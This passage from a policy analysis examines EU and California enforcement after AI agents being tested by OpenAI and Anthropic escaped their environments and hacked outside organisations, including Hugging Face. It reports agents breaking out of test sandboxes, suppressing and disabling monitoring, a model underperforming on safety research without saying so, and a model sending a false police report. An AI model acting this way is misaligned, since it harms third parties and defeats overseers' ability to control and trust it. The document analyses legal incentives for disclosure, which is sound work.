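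The European code puts its safety duties where, according to the model, they are least likely to backfire. But the model fits frontier developers imperfectly, because companies such as OpenAI also sell finished products built on their own AI models, and in those cases they have no specialist to leave the safety work to. The model also assumes that safety work accumulates, but adapting an AI model can weaken the safeguards its developer built in, as Laufer and colleagues acknowledge.

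### From questions to possible fines

The companies in that model obey every rule because the penalties are strict. In Europe, companies are still finding out how strict the AI Office will be. The Lawfare article *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the office's first months of enforcement will influence whether providers take the code seriously or treat it as symbolic. Evidence from the American paper mills supports this, since fining one mill made others in the state more careful.

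The first test came when AI agents broke out of test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and hacked other organisations. On 31 July 2026, two days before its enforcement powers began, the Commission said it was talking to both companies (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). In August it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, called these requests the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act.

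By mid-October the Commission was investigating both companies over the hacks, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The companies had voluntarily handed over some documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). A company's first answers to a regulator are often incomplete for innocent reasons, so the gaps may not have been deliberate.

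On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or slip to January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). On the public evidence as of 6 December, the Commission had not opened a formal case against either company.

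The difference matters because the Commission can use its investigative powers before it opens the proceedings that may lead to a fine. After opening them, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It can also close the case without a fine, and a fined company can ask the EU's Court of Justice to review the fine.

But Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that a company can be fined simply for refusing an information request or giving misleading answers. Before August, the Commission had to rely on persuasion. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported that OpenAI had given the Commission access to a new model while Anthropic had yet to provide access to its Mythos model. Anthropic agreed in June, after months of requests. The approaching enforcement date may have encouraged Anthropic, but OpenAI had cooperated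 under the same timetable, so the companies' own attitudes evidently mattered too.

The expected penalty also depends on whether the AI Office can find breaches. It has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Some of its officials reportedly consider it understaffed. The office can evaluate models itself and has a secure channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), so it doesn't have to rely entirely on companies' own reports. Political pressure may also reduce the chance of a fine. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law.

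### Does the Act cover internal testing?

The Commission could lose these cases even if it pursued them vigorously. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Both hacks happened during testing, so some lawyers doubt that the Commission can punish them. But Bloomberg's sources said the hacks could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

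The Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes, support a broad reading of the duty. Under them, a model's life begins with its main training run, and providers must assess systemic risks continuously from then on. On this reading, a company can't wait until launch to assess whether its model might break into other people's computers. But guidelines can't override an exemption in the Act, and a court might decide that the duty applies during development only for models that the company later releases.

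The model's status could therefore be decisive. A company testing a model it already sold would find it harder to argue that the test came before the model reached the market. A company might also have put an unreleased model into service by using it for its own work. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* argues that such internal use can bring an AI system under the Act, but concedes that the position is less certain for general-purpose models. The Act also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but that phrase refers to planned trials outside the laboratory, so it fits an agent's unplanned escape poorly.

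Under a broad exemption, a developer could be fined heavily for weak safeguards on a model it sells, but not for carelessly testing a more capable model it hasn't released. Delaying the release could reduce its legal risk without reducing the danger the tests pose to outsiders. Even if the Commission lost on this point, it could still fine a company for misleading answers about the hacks, but that would punish poor disclosure, not the poor containment that caused the damage.

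## OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in: disclosure followed by lawsuits

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI announced the break-in, let outsiders investigate it, and over the next few months published several more unflattering findings about its models. California sued the company in November and used some of those findings as evidence. Other developers might conclude that it is safer to disclose less. But California also accuses OpenAI of not disclosing most of its incidents, so the suit could instead encourage developers to disclose more.

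### From disclosure to lawsuit

Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July. The company says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, which also published findings. OpenAI therefore had little chance of keeping the break-in from the public, so its announcement is weak evidence of how it treats incidents that no outsider has noticed.

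In the following weeks, OpenAI was more open than it had to be. It let METR investigate the agents' behaviour, and METR published its findings in August. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes a 26 August report in which OpenAI acknowledged that its models had also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on the 30th. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) links the subpoena to a series of incidents, not just the one in July. A coalition of 15 states also demanded transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

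OpenAI kept publishing while California investigated it. In early October it reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Later that month, METR reported that two outside researchers had found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. On 4 November OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Outsiders would have struggled to discover that themselves, so the November report is much better evidence of OpenAI's candour than the July announcement.

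OpenAI faced lawsuits on other subjects at the same time. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that private plaintiffs filed a proposed class action over the collection of children's data on 13 October, and that eight state attorneys general sued the next day. The states allege that OpenAI's chatbot has hurt children and given adults dangerous advice. These suits make it harder to attribute any later change in OpenAI's openness to the Hugging Face case alone.

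California sued on 16 November, less than four months after OpenAI's first announcement.

### Older laws instead of SB 53

The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other law lets the state sue to end a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, divides the unfair-competition claims into creating a nuisance, deceiving people, and developing highly capable models without safeguards to match the risk. This breakdown does not mention SB 53 either.

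Under the nuisance theory, OpenAI's testing is a danger to anyone with a computer connected to the internet. California has used public nuisance law against an industry before. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), an appeals court upheld liability for companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes, knowing it was hazardous. Liability can therefore depend heavily on what a company knew, and a developer's published research on the dangers of its models would help to prove that.

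SB 53 would have been a poor fit for the break-in because it mainly covers deaths, injuries and enormous financial losses. In February, a watchdog had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and the company told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. The November suit doesn't appear to test that accusation.

California wants a penalty of $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law by each defendant, OpenAI's foundation and its for-profit company. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum SB 53 allows for a single violation. But a court could count each misleading message as a violation instead. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for the deceptive marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for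 each of more than 240,000 violations.

The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to return any money it obtained improperly, surrender any profits from the alleged violations, stop the practices, and end the nuisance. If a judge ordered OpenAI to secure its test environments before further testing, the delay could cost it more than the penalties.

The choice of law matters for voluntary promises in general because Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their more ambitious commitments outside the documents SB 53 enforces. If California can treat safety assurances as ordinary business claims, the state could punish a company for a misleading assurance wherever it appeared. Developers would then have reason to replace checkable statements with vague ones, because courts rarely punish general boasts such as "we take safety seriously."

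### What the state took from OpenAI's own statements

The deception claim compares OpenAI's assurances with what happened in July.

| What OpenAI had assured the public, according to the state | What the state alleges |
|---|---|
| It monitored its models robustly | It learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later |
| It tested models in environments secure enough to contain them | Hundreds of agents reached the internet and attacked another company |
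| It kept experiments under strict control and constant oversight | In the preceding weeks it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped |

The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. To argue that the danger continues, it cites OpenAI's October report about agents disabling their monitoring and another report from about a month later that found more capable models are harder to supervise. It argues that OpenAI knew the risk because the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

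Bonta's office quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see "a meaningful risk" that rapid progress will lead to a catastrophic loss of control. This is a general warning about the pace of AI development, so it doesn't show that staff had warned managers about the tests that went wrong in July.

During the investigation, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, Xinhua reported. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, about a third at most. Some of the gap may have innocent causes, since a company needs time to investigate an incident and may not want to announce a weakness in somebody else's computers before the owner has fixed it. The state alleges that OpenAI refused to provide details of every incident it knew about and answered the subpoenas mainly with blog posts, other public information and redacted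 messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, objected that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The objection has some merit. A few days earlier, four nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes an Anthropic model that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. But a shared technical problem doesn't excuse a company that misled people about how well it was controlling the problem. It also isn't surprising that California started with the company behind an attack by about 700 agents. The objection is stronger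 as a point about incentives, because if regulators mainly sue the developers they know most about, other developers will want regulators to know less about them.

### How lawsuits could chill candour

OpenAI voluntarily published most of what it disclosed about its models' behaviour, including some faults that only its own researchers could see. Other developers need this information because they may be training models with the same faults. If a finding appears in a legal complaint within weeks of publication, a company's lawyers will want to read the next one before it is published. They may delay it, soften it or ask why the researchers are looking for such problems at all. The last response is the most harmful because a company that never investigates has nothing to disclose to regulators either.

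In their suit, the nonprofits use the companies' own statements about risk to argue that a court must stop them. One is an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25 per cent chance that AI's future goes very badly. The nonprofits would have had less to quote if executives had called the technology safe.

California's Evidence Code already makes some allowance for this problem. It generally stops plaintiffs from using later repairs to prove a company was at fault, because companies might otherwise put repairs off. In August OpenAI said it was creating more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and using more computing power for monitoring (Lecher, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*). The state may find it hard to use those improvements as proof of fault. But American courts have often declined to protect a company's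 investigation of an accident in the same way, so fixing a fault quietly can be legally safer than explaining it.

Regulators could promise not to use voluntary reports against the companies that file them, as the FAA does for pilots. Such a promise might have covered OpenAI's October findings about monitoring, but it would not have covered misleading assurances or the attack, which Hugging Face had discovered on its own.

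### How lawsuits could encourage it

Without lawsuits, a developer can admit to an incident, earn some credit for honesty and leave other people with the costs. Hugging Face had to investigate an attack it had done nothing to invite. The California Attorney General's announcement of the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), objects to making the public pay for protection against OpenAI's experiments.

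Voluntary disclosure also leaves the company to decide what counts as an incident and which ones to mention. The figure of more than 80 came out only after the state began asking questions. Vinyas argues that if OpenAI did stonewall the investigation, it is hard to believe its public statements about the importance of transparency were in good faith.

Disclosure can apparently bring some change without a lawsuit. OpenAI announced its new safeguards in August, before the state had announced its investigation. When METR's outside test began, OpenAI did not monitor the training runs in which its models learn by trial and error, but by October it was monitoring all of those runs for its most capable models. Publicity, embarrassment and the wish to avoid another attack were apparently enough to prompt these changes, though OpenAI may also have been trying to avoid the kind of suit it later faced.

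Developers can also face lawsuits for staying silent. British Columbia has sued OpenAI for allegedly failing to report violent activity on ChatGPT by a person who later carried out a mass school shooting. A lawsuit's effect on openness depends on whether it deters developers more from publishing incidents or from hiding them.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer suffers 10 units of harm from bad publicity if it publishes an incident, 20 if it hides the incident and is found out, and none if the incident stays hidden. The developer does better to publish whenever the chance of exposure is above one in two. The table shows what happens if lawsuits add 10 units of harm for any incident that becomes public, and if courts then add another 30 for hiding it.

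| Legal consequences | Cost of publishing | Cost of hiding, if exposed | Developer publishes if the chance of exposure is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | 1 in 2 |
| Damages for the incident | 20 | 30 | 2 in 3 |
| Damages, plus a penalty for hiding it | 20 | 60 | 1 in 3 |

Damages alone make the developer more secretive, but adding a large enough penalty for concealment makes it less secretive than it would be with neither. California is pursuing OpenAI for the incidents and for misleading the public about its safeguards. If the court punishes only the unsafe testing, developers will learn that they can be punished for incidents that become public. If it also punishes misleading assurances, hiding incidents will look riskier, although developers could respond by giving fewer assurances.

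Even a heavy penalty for concealment does little to deter it when the chance of exposure is close to zero. A developer whose agents hack another company will probably be exposed if that company notices, but one whose model does poor safety research on purpose probably won't be unless its own staff speak up or an outsider has access to its records.

### What has changed since the suits

Three weeks after California sued, there was no clear sign that developers had become more secretive. OpenAI had published some of its most embarrassing findings after receiving the subpoena, which counts against a simple theory that legal threats silence companies. However, researchers may have started that work months earlier, and the state had not yet quoted OpenAI's reports in a complaint. On 3 December researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and two outside groups published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*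 (2026), a mathematical account of how training can favour traits such as seeking reward. Developers were still publishing on misbehaviour, but a general theory is much less useful to a plaintiff than a report of an incident.

Both companies have also given outsiders more access. In October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November OpenAI announced similar agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

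California's suit can't have caused Anthropic's agreement, which came a month earlier, and OpenAI had probably negotiated most of its own terms before the state filed. The investigation may have given OpenAI a reason to finish them, since a company accused of secrecy benefits from credible witnesses. But a plaintiff can subpoena an assessor as well as a developer, so lawyers may push to narrow the agreements' scope at renewal.

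A developer's power to redact has already limited what an assessor could publish. In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic cited the commercial and safety concern that the evidence could help other developers move faster. So if OpenAI's assessors publish less next year, competition could be the cause, even if a lawsuit is in progress.

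Legal risk probably led Anthropic to disclose a danger in its share prospectus. In an amended version of 10 November, the company warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. Omitting the warning would have been risky, because American securities law lets investors sue a company that leaves an important risk out of such a document. Including it also carried legal risk, and the nonprofits quoted it against Anthropic that same week. Companies usually list every risk their lawyers can think of, though, so a prospectus is a poor guide to how frank they are elsewhere.

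### What would settle it

A few weeks of publications can't show whether lawsuits deter openness, especially when the suits overlap with the European inquiries and competition between developers. Counting published incidents for longer would not be enough either. If OpenAI disclosed 27 of 80 incidents in one period and 40 of 200 in the next, it would appear more open even though the share it disclosed had fallen from 34 to 20 per cent.

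A useful record would show when each developer discovered an incident, when it told a regulator, and when it told the public. It would also separate incidents that a victim had noticed from those that only the developer could see, because fear of legal action should affect disclosure of the second group most. Comparing OpenAI with developers that California has not sued would help a little, but those developers also read the complaint and may have changed their disclosure habits.

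SB 53 will supply part of this. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, with company names removed. The law's narrow definition of an incident will exclude many escapes from test environments, and readers won't be able to compare companies without their names. Embedded assessors could do better if they published the total number of incidents in a developer's internal records alongside the number the developer had disclosed. Their contracts would have to prevent the developer from redacting the total.
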